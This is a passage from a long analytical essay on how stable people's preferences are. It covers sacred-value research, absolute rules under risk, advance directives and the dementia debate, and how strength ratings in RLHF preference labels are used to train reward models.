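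Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. When Israel made one, the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust roughly halved. When the Palestinians made one, the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers fell to about a quarter. These concessions did not make people more confident that the deal would succeed, so confidence in the deal doesn't seem to explain the change.

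A large margin cannot explain the effect of the material offers. In a model that adds up costs and benefits, an extra billion dollars should make a deal slightly better, or make no difference if the loss is infinitely bad, but it should never make the deal worse. Ginges and colleagues suggest that absolutists follow a moral rule against measuring a sacred value in material terms, so the offer itself offends them. They did not ask whether anyone would accept a deal, though, and people who oppose a deal more calmly still oppose it. *What Sustains Wars*, a later overview of this kind of research, warns that attempts to buy off committed extremists could backfire in the same way.

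Even considering such an offer can cause offence. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a *sacred value* as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendent significance, which rules out comparisons with ordinary goods. They asked 228 people to judge a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. They call this kind of choice, between a sacred value and money, a *taboo trade-off*. Outrage averaged 1.5 on a seven-point scale when the director quickly chose to save the boy, and 3.4 when he made the same choice after long thought. Long thought had the opposite effect in a *tragic trade-off*, a choice between two sacred values. When the director had to choose between two boys who needed the same liver, outrage averaged 4.4 after a quick decision and 3.2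 after a long one.

People who think it shameful to weigh a child's life against money may refuse to look for counterexamples, which complicates any test of reflection. They may also answer quickly and easily. Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, propose that sacred values can make decisions easier because people exclude them from trade-offs. An observer could mistake this ease for the result of a careful comparison that strongly favored one option.

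People's refusal to trade off a value they call absolute can depend on how the choice is presented. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once it is reframed as routine or tragic. Answering their objections also persuades some of them. According to *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post about Tetlock's research, about 90% of people opposed markets in human organs and adoption rights, and about 60% still did after the researchers answered their stated reasons.

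### An absolute rule under risk

Suppose an official must never cause a species to go extinct, whatever the benefit, and has to decide on irrigation projects that would each feed thousands of people. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) sets out three ways to apply such a rule when outcomes are uncertain and finds problems with all of them.

If the rule forbids any chance of extinction, the official can't approve any project, because none has a risk of exactly zero, and almost every other act would be forbidden for the same reason. If the rule applies only when extinction is certain, it forbids almost nothing, because hardly any outcome is certain in advance.

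If the official compromises by setting a limit, such as a 1% chance of extinction, this still creates a rate of exchange between species and food, even if the official never meant to set one. The official may approve a project with a 0.8% risk, and then a second one like it. If the risks are independent, the two projects together have a risk of 1 − 0.992², or about 1.6%, so the limit rules out the pair even though it allows each project separately. If the official judges every project separately and approves 100 of them, the chance of at least one extinction is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. In the long run, the official will cause about one extinction for every 125 projects.

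Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, replies that moral prohibitions apply to intentional acts rather than ranking outcomes. In one of his examples, a truck driver carrying food to a famine could arrive sooner by cutting across farmland. If children often run through the fields where the driver can't see them, driving across is wrong. At harvest time, when a strictly enforced rule keeps the children away, the driver ought to go, although a small risk remains. Tenenbaum argues that the level of risk changes what the driver is doing. On this view, crossing a field that is almost certainly empty is a different kind of act from killing, so the driver can go without weighing the badness of killing a child, multiplied by its probability, against the benefit of the food.

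People who approved the wheat could defend themselves in the same way, by saying that approving a crop with a remote risk is not the same act as wiping out a species. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) offers absolutists a different defence, arguing that they can handle risk with standard expected utility theory.

Other findings fit the idea that these values are rules of conduct. Baron and Leshner note that people with protected values for forests think they should not buy shares in a company that destroys them, even if the purchase would have no effect. An objection to the act of selling would also explain why material offers backfire. But a simple rule of conduct does not explain why the number of dolphins mattered, since killing one in a net is the same kind of act as killing 125. At least some people seem to have meant a rule against serious harm, without saying where serious harm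 begins.

### The value and the claim of no exceptions

The counterexamples in the fourth experiment help show what people were giving up. Participants reconsidered 51 protected values and found no counterexample for 18 of them. They found one for the other 33, then dropped the absolute claim for 17 of those and kept it for 16. In 20 of the 33 counterexamples, the benefit was of the same kind as the harm, such as letting some species die out to save a greater number. Only nine named a different kind of benefit.

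Someone who would sacrifice two species to save 20 has abandoned the rule against ever causing an extinction, but may care about species as much as before. Participants may have thought of such examples because they had already answered questions about similar choices. They had stated the most harm they would cause to prevent a larger harm, such as the number of children a vaccine could kill if it prevented 1,000 deaths. After participants looked for counterexamples, the share who made absolute claims fell by 14 percentage points. The harm they would accept rose by only about 2.5 for every 100 prevented, and fell by about 2 where they had not looked.

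Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held". That phrase fits the claim that a value has no exceptions better than it fits the value itself. They add that someone who drops the claim may still demand a very large benefit in return, and people with protected values remained far more reluctant to approve the wheat at every level of risk. Reflection mostly weakened people's claim that they would never make an exception, with little sign that they cared less about what they were protecting.

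## Advance directives for medical treatment

An *advance directive* records what medical treatment a person wants, or who should decide about it, in case the person later becomes unable to decide. The people who told Baron and Leshner that nothing could justify an extinction could drop the claim a few minutes later, but someone who writes a directive may not get the chance to change it. Because a directive turns a stated preference into a near-fixed constraint on doctors, it is the closest existing parallel to locking someone's preferences into an AI system. About one in three American adults has one, according to *Advance Directives* (2020), a guide from the Arkansas Center for Health Improvement (ACHI).

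Some directives appoint a proxy to make the decisions. Others, known as living wills, give doctors instructions, such as not to prolong life in a persistent vegetative state or never to stop treatment. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes only refusals of treatment binding. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, an adult refusing life-prolonging treatment must be able to make the decision, specify in writing which treatments to withhold and when, state that the refusal applies even if it shortens life, and sign in front of a witness, who also signs.

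The refusal takes effect once the person can no longer make the decision. Doctors may not override it just because they think treatment would do more good, but they may set it aside if they have reason to believe the person failed to foresee something that would have changed the decision. A refusal also lapses if the person has since done something clearly inconsistent with it. The person can withdraw it, even by word of mouth, but only while still able to make the decision. In Texas, by contrast, patients can revoke a directive whatever their mental state. The two rules have the same result for someone in a coma, but not for someone with dementia who asks for treatment.

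### How often treatment choices change

In *Stability of end-of-life preferences*, Auriemma, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) reviewed studies in which people stated their treatment wishes more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same.

Preferences did not obviously change more over longer intervals. Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues, in *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, found that 81% of patients with a life expectancy of six months or less gave the same answer a month later. Among 85 older people in Granada, 86% had not changed their preferences after 18 months, according to *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013). These groups differed in health and answered different questions, so the comparison is only weak evidence against steady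 drift.

A smaller study does suggest some drift. Researchers asked 50 older people to imagine seven states of poor health, such as coma or constant severe pain, and say whether they would rather live or die in each. They asked again 5 to 16 months later. As AHRQ's *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* reports, about 30% of people changed their answer for five of the seven states. If noise caused all of these changes, the typical margin was only about 0.9σ, slightly less than in the contested choices between kidney patients. However, people were less consistent when the interviews were further apart, which noise alone would not explain. (AHRQ is a US government agency for health research.)

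A more recent review seems to show much less stability. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, examined 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. But Murali and colleagues counted anyone who changed at least once, and some researchers had asked as many as seven times. Suppose a patient has a fixed preference and states it correctly 85% of the time. The chance of at least one change across n interviews is then

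1 − 0.85ⁿ − 0.15ⁿ,

which is about 26% for two interviews, 48% for four and 68% for seven.

In this example, each interview after the second adds about 8 percentage points on average. In the 15 better studies, Murali and colleagues found that each additional interview was associated with a 7-percentage-point increase in the share of patients who had changed their preferences. They detected no effect of the time between interviews or the total length of the study. Noise would produce roughly this pattern, although 15 studies are too few to rule out drift.

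Noise still matters when a patient signs only one directive. If people state their usual preference 85% of the time, 15% of directives would record the opposite of what the person normally wants, even if nobody changed their mind. People presumably take more care over a legal document than over a survey, so the real figure may be lower.

### Whether firmer choices last longer

Refusals of treatment seem to last longer than acceptances, a pattern Auriemma and colleagues found across the research they reviewed. In a 1994 study, Marion Danis and colleagues interviewed older Americans twice, two years apart, and found that those who wanted the least treatment were the most likely to keep to their choices. *National End-of-Life Treatment Preferences Are Stable Over Time* describes a survey in which about 600 older Americans answered the same questions in 2012 and 2018. According to Physician's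 Weekly, among those who first refused life-prolonging treatment, 92% refused it again for a scenario of severe disability and 86% for one of severe pain.

Refusals can look more stable than acceptances simply because most people refuse. Suppose everyone has an independent 80% chance of refusing a treatment each time they are asked. Then 80% of those who refuse the first time will refuse again, while 20% of those who accept will accept again, even though everyone's preference is equally strong.

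The severity of the illness provides a better test. In a study published in 2003, Peter Ditto and colleagues asked 332 older adults whether they would want each of four treatments in nine imagined illnesses, and asked them again one and two years later. Their choices were most stable for the mildest and the most serious illnesses. This fits the hypothesis, because most people probably find it easy to accept treatment for a mild illness and to refuse it when there is no hope of recovery, while more people find the choice hard in between. But noise alone could also produce this pattern.

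*The stability of care preferences following acute illness* reports that over 24 weeks, 61% of frail older people were consistent about whether extending life was important, compared with 86% for being comfortable. At any one time, 32 to 43% rated extending life as important, while 82 to 89% rated comfort as important. If each rating counts simply as "important" or not, people answering at random in those proportions would have been consistent about 29% of the time on extending life and 65% on comfort. That gap is larger than the observed one, so the figures are poor evidence that people held their preference for comfort more firmly.

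Few researchers measured how firmly people held a choice separately from what they chose. In one study that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients with no clear preference about where to die were the most likely to change their answer, and those who wanted to die at home were the least likely. In another study, patients who initially wanted less intensive treatment were more likely to change their goals, which doesn't fit the usual pattern of refusals being more stable.

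Auriemma and colleagues found more stable preferences among people who had already discussed or planned their care. Planning may have helped them settle their views, or people with settled views may be more willing to plan. Murali and colleagues found no clear benefit from planning, including in four randomised trials, which is some evidence for the second explanation.

### Illness and hospital stays

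Auriemma and colleagues found no consistent relationship between changes in health and changes in preferences. In Granada, the death of a relative made a detectable difference, but a hospital stay did not. Ditto and colleagues found that people whose physical or mental health had declined tended to want less treatment.

Some of these effects may be temporary. In a later study, Ditto and colleagues interviewed older people before a hospital stay, soon after it and some months later. Interest in life-sustaining treatment fell after the stay and then returned to near its earlier level. Someone who rewrote a directive shortly after leaving hospital might therefore record a preference that would not last.

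Changing a preference after learning the facts is different from drift. Murali and colleagues report that in three of the four studies that examined it, patients' understanding of their prognosis was related to whether their preferences changed. Patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to change their preferences, and in one study they shifted towards wanting more aggressive treatment. A patient who wrongly expects a cure may hold a strong preference until a doctor corrects the belief.

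### Changes people do not notice

The right to revise a directive helps people only if they know that it no longer matches their wishes. In a 2008 experiment by Stefanie Sharman, Elizabeth Loftus, Ditto and others, older adults made choices about treatment and tried to recall them a year later. When their choices had changed, they wrongly remembered the new choice as their original one about three-quarters of the time. The relatives and friends they had picked as proxies made this mistake even more often.

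People seem to reconstruct what they used to want from what they want now. This resembles choice blindness, except that nobody swapped their answers. If an answer changed only because of noise, the person's preference didn't change, so there was nothing to notice. Either way, someone who wrongly believes that a directive matches their present wishes has no reason to reread it.

Fewer people seem to revise their documents than change their answers in interviews. Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021), in *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, analysed reports from 5,646 older Americans about whether their living wills limited treatment. Within eight years, 700 (about 12%) reported a change. Some of the others may have had no reason to change their living wills, but some may have left outdated ones in place.

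### The contented patient with dementia

A medical student named Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) recounts that she painted the same picture every day and read a mystery novel in no apparent order, and that Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin later imagined that Margo, before her illness, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. If she now needs such treatment, should her doctors let her die?

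*Autonomy and the Demented Self* (Dworkin, 1986) argues for following the directive. Dworkin says that people's knowledge of their own interests can't be the only reason we let them make choices that harm them, because we also let people smoke when they themselves think they shouldn't. He concludes that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives around their own values. Someone with serious dementia can no longer do this, so the directive is their last decision with that kind of authority.

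In later work, Dworkin added an argument about what is good for Margo. He distinguished her *experiential interests*, such as the pleasure of painting, from her *critical interests* in what makes her life as a whole a success. He argued that her earlier view still determines her critical interests because she can no longer form a view about her whole life, and that these interests count for more than her experiential ones.

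Dworkin supports the argument with the case of a Jehovah's Witness who has formally refused blood transfusions but begs for one when he is about to die. Dworkin argues that if the man is competent, doctors should give him the transfusion, even if they are sure he will regret it tomorrow. If an accident has deranged him and he would be appalled by the transfusion once he recovered, they should not. Dworkin infers that the decision depends on whether the man was competent when he changed his mind, not on whether he will regret the treatment.

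Someone could accept Dworkin's verdicts on both cases and still treat Margo. Doctors should give the competent man his transfusion, so future regret alone is not enough to override a plea. The deranged man is both incompetent and certain to regret the treatment, so his case does not show that incompetence would be enough without regret. Margo is incompetent, but she will never recover and regret the treatment.

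Dworkin gives authority to a past decision only if the person did not change their mind while still competent. Many people change their answers within a year or two, often without realising it, so an old directive is uncertain evidence of a person's last competent view. This is a reason to doubt a single document, not Dworkin's principle. Someone who had repeated the same refusal for years would much more clearly meet his condition. Dworkin also grants that much of his argument would fail if serious dementia ended one person's existence and began another's, though he believes it does not.

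Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. One reason is that the decision can affect only the patient's present and future. Treating Margo cannot damage the years in which she valued her independence, but withholding treatment would end a life she enjoys. Another reason is that healthy people may misjudge what dementia would be like for them. If Margo had expected constant misery, her refusal would have rested partly on a mistake.

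That second reason does not apply to everyone. A person may know that people with dementia can be happy and still not want to live that way. If a patient's present contentment always overrode the directive, nobody could refuse treatment in advance for that reason. Dresser avoids this result by saying only that doctors should sometimes disregard the directive, but this leaves them to decide when.

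Present wishes do not always deserve authority either. Carter observes that few of us would want to be held to values we expressed under a powerful hallucinogen. Dworkin's defenders could say the same about values expressed during dementia. But the drug's effects are temporary, unlike dementia, so this comparison has the same weakness as the Jehovah's Witness case.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska proposed asking whether the patient still values anything, which means thinking it important and not merely wanting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a woman who used to value independence above everything and refused in advance to have her life prolonged if she developed Alzheimer's disease. She no longer cares about independence, but she still cares about her family. On Jaworska's view, her present values should guide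 her doctors even though she is too confused to act on them without help. Carter goes further and argues that if a painless treatment would save Margo's life, doctors should give it to her because she has an authentic preference to live.

The woman's earlier preference probably had a very large margin, but most of it depended on how much she valued independence. When the disease removed that value, the margin disappeared. The change didn't come from reflection, so it is unclear whether her new preference has a better claim than the old one. The size of the original margin can't settle this, because it only shows how much she once cared, which both sides of the dispute accept.

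### Reviews, revocation and proxies

Regular reviews would catch some outdated directives, but Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, note that existing research does not show how often to hold them. The researchers whose work AHRQ summarises suggest updating directives when patients enter hospital. That is a sensible time to check a document, but because the effect Ditto and colleagues found was temporary, doctors should ask again after the patient recovers before treating a new answer as settled. They should also explain the patient's prognosis before asking.

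The reviewer should ask the questions again before showing the person the old form. Otherwise, people who misremember their earlier choices may approve whatever they see above their own signature. Asking each question on several separate occasions would also help identify settled preferences. Someone with a margin of 2σ would give the same answer three times in a row about 93% of the time, compared with 28% for someone with a margin of 0.25σ. A missed review should prompt a reminder and not cancel the directive, since the people most likely to miss a review include those who have just lost the ability to write a new directive.

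Revocation should be easy for anyone who is still competent. For people who are not, the choice between the English rule and the Texan one depends largely on the dispute over Margo. Doctors can usually stop a treatment they started by mistake but cannot reverse a death, which favours acting on a plea for treatment while they find out more. A Jehovah's Witness might reply that an unwanted transfusion can't be reversed either.

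A proxy can respond to circumstances that the patient did not foresee, but needs to know how strictly the patient wanted the instructions followed. People differ greatly about this. In 1992, Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients whether they would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease, and how much freedom their doctors and proxies should have to override that choice if overriding it seemed best for the patient. About 39% would allow no freedom, and 31% would allow complete freedom. A directive could include a question about how much freedom to allow with each instruction, so that patients who want a fixed rule can have one and others can rely on someone else's judgment.

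## Preference labels for training language models

A *preference label* is a person's recorded judgment that one AI response is better than another. Like an advance directive, it stays in effect long after the person gave it, and developers seldom ask the same person again. Many labels also include a rating of how much better the response was, so engineers who train language models already have to decide how to treat strong and weak preferences.

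### From labels to a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the labels to train a *reward model*, which gives each response a score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The reward model usually relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If g is the score of response A minus the score of response B, then

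P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)).

This is Luce's rule, where an option's score is the logarithm of its weight. The gap g is therefore a fitted preference margin. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that a person prefers A, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

Training minimises the average of −ln P(chosen), where P(chosen) is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. This loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.31 when the chosen one scores 1 point higher and 0.05 when it scores 3 points higher. A label changes the scores a lot if it contradicts the model's prediction, but hardly at all if the model already predicted it with confidence.

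The labels come from many *annotators*, the people who compare the responses, and each pair usually gets only a few labels. So the gap, like any group's choice share, reflects both how consistently each person chooses and how much people disagree.

### Adding the strength of the label

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier generation of its language models, describes a simple way to use strength ratings. Annotators chose between two responses and said whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or that they were unsure). Meta then subtracted a margin m from the gap, so that the loss became

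ln(1 + e^(−(g − m))).

With m = 3, the loss when the two scores differ by 3 is 0.69, the same as for equal scores without the margin, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. The table shows how often the reward model agreed with new labels about helpfulness.

| Label | Margin m | Agreement without the margin | Agreement with the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 79.1% | 80.7% |
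| Better | 2 | 66.9% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1 | 59.8% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 54.5% | 54.3% |

The margin helped very little, and it pushed scores towards the extremes. Meta dropped it from the next generation because the benefit shrank as the data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The differences between the rows are much larger than the margin's effect. A model trained on other labels predicted strong preferences far better than weak ones, which suggests that stated strength and fitted margins partly measure the same thing. But the figures don't show whether the weak labels came from people who would change their own answers or from people who disagreed with one another.

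Later developers have mostly used strength to decide how much each label counts. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiplied the loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", which is like repeating the stronger labels. Their reward model scored 92.7 on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. A model trained with Llama 2's margin and one trained with no strength information both scored 91.5. Another recipe, which *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes and adapts, uses multipliers of 1, 3 and 10. There, the language model GPT-4o rates how much better the chosen response is, so the rating need not match the strength of any person's preference.

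All these numbers are guesses about what people mean by their ratings. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimate that meaning from the data instead. Their model learns a set of cut-offs along the scale of gaps. When the gap is g, the chance that an annotator's rating falls above cut-off c is 1/(1 + e^(−(g − c))). If the cut-off for "much better" is 3 and the gap is 1, the annotator will give that rating about 12% of the time.

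The symmetric version of this method, which treats preferences for either response alike, had the best average score in 7 of 12 comparisons with other ways of using strength. It also made 35% fewer errors on RewardBench than a model that ignored strength, and the average gap on the pairs it got wrong fell by 87%. The 87% figure may exaggerate the improvement, because the method penalises large cut-offs, which would tend to shrink the gaps on all pairs, including those the model gets right.

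Learned cut-offs could help when annotators use the same rating scale differently. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible case in a set of 40,476 comparisons. Annotators from one company most often called a response "better", while those from another gave more hedged ratings, and their average labels clustered around zero. The companies may have trained people to use the scale differently, in which case a cautious annotator's "slightly better" could reflect as large a margin as another annotator's "better". The second company's prompts may also have produced more evenly matched responses.

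Not all recent work uses strength ratings. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a large reward model trained with the plain Bradley-Terry formula. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues that ignoring the distance between responses can make a reward model overfit noisy data. Neither approach shows whether the person who gave a strong label would give it again.

### Asking again after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) tested this directly. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One response in each pair drew on stored information about the person, and the other did not. Participants could call either response "much better" or "slightly better", or say the two were about the same.

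Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 34 of the 46 they had first labelled "much better" (73.9%) and in 17 of the 29 they had labelled "slightly better" (58.6%). This test is fairer than the kidney studies in one way, because people stated the strength of their preference before they gave the second answer. The kidney studies estimated each person's margins from all of that person's sessions.

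The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be chance. If both kinds of label had the same true agreement rate, the best estimate of it would be 51/75, or 68%. The standard error of the difference would then be

√(0.68 × 0.32 × (1/46 + 1/29)) ≈ 0.11.

The observed difference of 0.153 is about 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 17% of the time. This calculation treats the 75 comparisons as independent, although each person contributed seven or eight on average. One or two erratic people who often chose "slightly better" could account for much of the gap. If each person mostly used one label, and results from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the difference would be only about 1.1 standard errors. Even with independent answers, a study would need about 150 repeats of each kind of label to have an 80% chance of detecting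 a true difference of this size.

Under the simplest random utility model, agreement rates of 73.9% and 58.6% imply choice probabilities of about 0.85 and 0.71, or margins of 1.0σ and 0.55σ. A "much better" label would therefore be about as repeatable as a contested choice between kidney patients. Its Bradley-Terry gap would be only about 1.7, well below 3, the largest margin used in Llama 2.

These estimates are probably too low because people could also answer "about the same". Someone who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" had not reversed a preference, but apparently counted as inconsistent. People chose "about the same" for 18% of the usable judgments in the main study, so someone answering at random in those proportions would pick the original side again only 41% of the time. The option also lowers agreement more for "slightly better" than for stronger preferences, because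 "slightly better" is next to it on the scale. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators who repeated their ratings of how similar two responses were never moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. A one-point move is enough to turn "slightly better" into a tie.

The researchers decided that the weaker labels were too inconsistent, so they trained and tested their reward model only on the stronger ones, which made up 291 of the 821 judgments. The model predicted 72.8% of them correctly, which the researchers describe as approaching the 73.9% agreement rate in the retest. But a model could exceed that rate. If people choose their usual response 85% of the time, a model that always predicts the usual response will be right 85% of the time. Two answers from the same person will agree less often because either one can differ from the usual response.

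The model was more accurate when it predicted a larger margin, and it was right 88.8% of the time on the quarter of comparisons where it was most confident. The researchers tested it on people whose labels were not in its training data, so this is good evidence that fitted margins predict strong labels, but it doesn't show that those people cared deeply about their choices. The two features with the most weight in the model were how many more headings a response had and how much longer it was. A difference can be easy to see without being important, as with the lottery prizes of £16 and £15.

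### When there may be no preference to measure

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels express no preference at all. They examined two existing datasets. In PRISM, people rated AI responses on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of various requests to an AI system.

These datasets were not designed as retests, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of prompts with similar meanings. A program converted each prompt into a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as a perfect match. The researchers required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, and counted a pair as inconsistent if a person's two scores differed by 15 points or more. They found that 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

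Some of these differences were reasonable. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had both the same prompt and the same response, and people may rate two different responses to one question differently. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers said four of those pairs differed enough that one prompt should have seemed more harmful. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time. One person gave 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls.

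In one of the clearest cases, one person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified this as a non-attitude, like the random political answers that Converse described. They contrasted it with one person's ratings of 87 and 54 for the same neutral answer to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Someone might sincerely see that answer as balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

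A random utility model can represent someone who chooses A 75% of the time as weakly preferring A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this interpretation is often right and that developers can defend training on such answers. However, they argue that the model does not distinguish weak preferences from answers with no preference behind them, or from answers that vary systematically with something irrelevant, such as wording or order.

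Suppose one annotator has a margin of 0.67σ in favour of A, and another has no preference but always picks the response shown second. If A is shown second three times out of four, both will choose A 75% of the time. If A is shown second only half the time, the annotator with a real preference will still choose A 75% of the time, but the other will drop to 50%. So the objection is correct about the recorded choices, but balancing the order answers part of it. Balancing still can't distinguish someone who has considered both responses and finds them equal from someone who never formed a view, since both may choose each response half the time. Adding an "unsure" option or asking for reasons might separate these two cases.

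The order of the responses seems to affect weak labels in practice. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators had to choose one response unless neither was valid. They preferred the second response in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. Most of this difference came from slight preferences, which favoured the second response by 18.5% to 14.8%. The stronger labels were almost evenly divided. Wang and colleagues note that better models may have written more of the second responses, but that should have skewed the stronger labels too. It seems more likely that annotators who could hardly tell the responses apart tended to favour the one they had read last.

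### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. For this result, they measured inconsistency without relying on similar pairs. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across themes.

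They split people at the median ratio, repeatedly drew groups of five, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the group rated it above 50. People with lower ratios rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Using only these people changed the majority judgment on 17 prompts, and using only people with higher ratios changed it on 11.

The ratio is a poor measure of unstable preferences. Within the theme of self-harm, one prompt might ask how to support a friend and another might ask for dangerous instructions. A careful person might rate them 10 and 90 and appear inconsistent, while someone who rated every mention of self-harm at 90 would appear perfectly consistent. This could also explain why "consistent" people gave higher ratings, since rating everything in a theme as highly harmful raises the average and lowers the variation. The 18.6% figure shows that the choice of annotators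 can change which requests count as harmful, but not that the excluded people would have changed their own answers.

### Discarding weak labels or counting them for less

If a weak label is right less often than a strong one, developers could discard it or give it less weight. When several people independently judge which of two responses is better, the best way to combine their votes is to weight each by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the vote is right. With the probabilities implied by the three-day retest, a "much better" vote would get a weight of 1.7 and a "slightly better" vote 0.9, so two slight preferences that agree would count for about as much as one strong preference. The retest results are uncertain enough that the true ratio could be quite different, but they don't suggest that weak labels are worthless.

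Discarding weak labels also makes close choices look less close. Suppose that people's momentary impressions of two responses, A and B, vary with a standard deviation of σ, and that they say "much better" whenever an impression favors either response by more than 1.5σ. The table shows the share of the remaining votes that go to A.

| True margin in favour of A | All labels count equally | Weak labels count one-third as much | Weak labels discarded |
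|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 60% | 63% | 72% |
| 1σ | 84% | 90% | 98% |

A reward model trained only on the strong labels would learn a margin of about 0.6σ for the first pair, more than twice the true value. Giving weak labels less weight would distort the margin much less. Afsharrad and colleagues' method should avoid the distortion altogether if their model of the ratings is right, because it treats "slightly better" as evidence of a small gap rather than as an unreliable report of a large one.

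Developers still have good reasons to discard some labels. If annotators did not read the responses, or if their answers depend on the order of the responses, giving those answers a lower weight removes only part of the error. Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes but not a consistent bias towards the second response. Developers can reduce that bias by showing each response first half of the time. If an annotator's repeated answers match no better than chance, excluding them may be the only remedy.

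Ghafouri and colleagues discuss both filtering and weighting but leave open whether either improves reward models. The results from HelpSteer2-Preference support unequal weights, since the model that counted slight preferences one-third as much as strong ones scored better than the model that counted them equally. But the researchers had already removed the pairs with a near-zero average rating, and RewardBench consists of pairs with an accepted right answer, so a reward model could score well on it and still handle disputed questions badly. The researchers who discarded weak labels in the retest study couldn't detect any harm from doing so either, because they tested only on strong labels.

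### Close calls that divide people

Discarding pairs with a weak average preference loses the most information when annotators firmly disagree. The filtering rules for HelpSteer2-Preference show how this can happen. Three to five people rated each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar ratings, discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart, and averaged them otherwise. They also discarded pairs whose average rounded to zero. The first rule removed 10% of the data and the second removed 22%. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a measure where 1 is perfect, mainly because the rules removed disagreements.

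If four people rate a pair −3, −3, 3 and 3, any three of their ratings span six points, so the pair is dropped from the dataset. If a fifth person adds another 3, the three most similar ratings are all 3, and the dataset records a unanimous strong preference, although two of the five people felt just as strongly the other way.

HelpSteer3-Preference uses the same procedure and explains that large disagreements suggest the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators missed something important. Removing a pair does little harm if one annotator overlooked a factual error. But if people disagree about whether an AI system should give its opinion on abortion, the language model will still have to answer that question after the pair is removed. The reward model will then score the answer by patterns learned elsewhere, which may include favoring headings and length.

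The share of weak labels also grows as language models improve. Meta found that annotators rated one response only negligibly better than the other much more often in later rounds, when both responses were usually good. Discarding weak labels would therefore remove more and more of the data, and the remaining pairs would increasingly be those in which one response had an obvious flaw.

Developers could ask the same annotators again to find out whether a close call comes from disagreement between people or from individuals wavering. An evenly split vote can hide firm individual preferences, as it did in the contested choices between kidney patients. If individual annotators change their answers, it makes sense to give those labels less weight. If annotators disagree but each repeats the same answer, each label is reliable, but the average doesn't represent anyone's preference. Ghafouri and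 colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labelling project would cost another $250. Repeating items would also help developers predict their models' errors, since the networks in the kidney study made more mistakes about people whose answers were unstable.

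## Whether a value learner should fix strong preferences and negotiate weak ones

A value learner that works for one person for years must decide what to do when its user gives a new answer that contradicts an old one, a problem that developers of reward models mostly avoid. One proposal is to sort preferences by margin, treating large-margin preferences as nearly fixed and small-margin ones as negotiable. The arguments for and against this rule depend on what its designer means by "nearly fixed", which can mean several things.

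### Three versions of the rule

A woman might use an AI assistant to handle her travel, post and medical records. She might feel strongly that it should never show her genetic test results to her relatives, but only mildly prefer hotels near the station.
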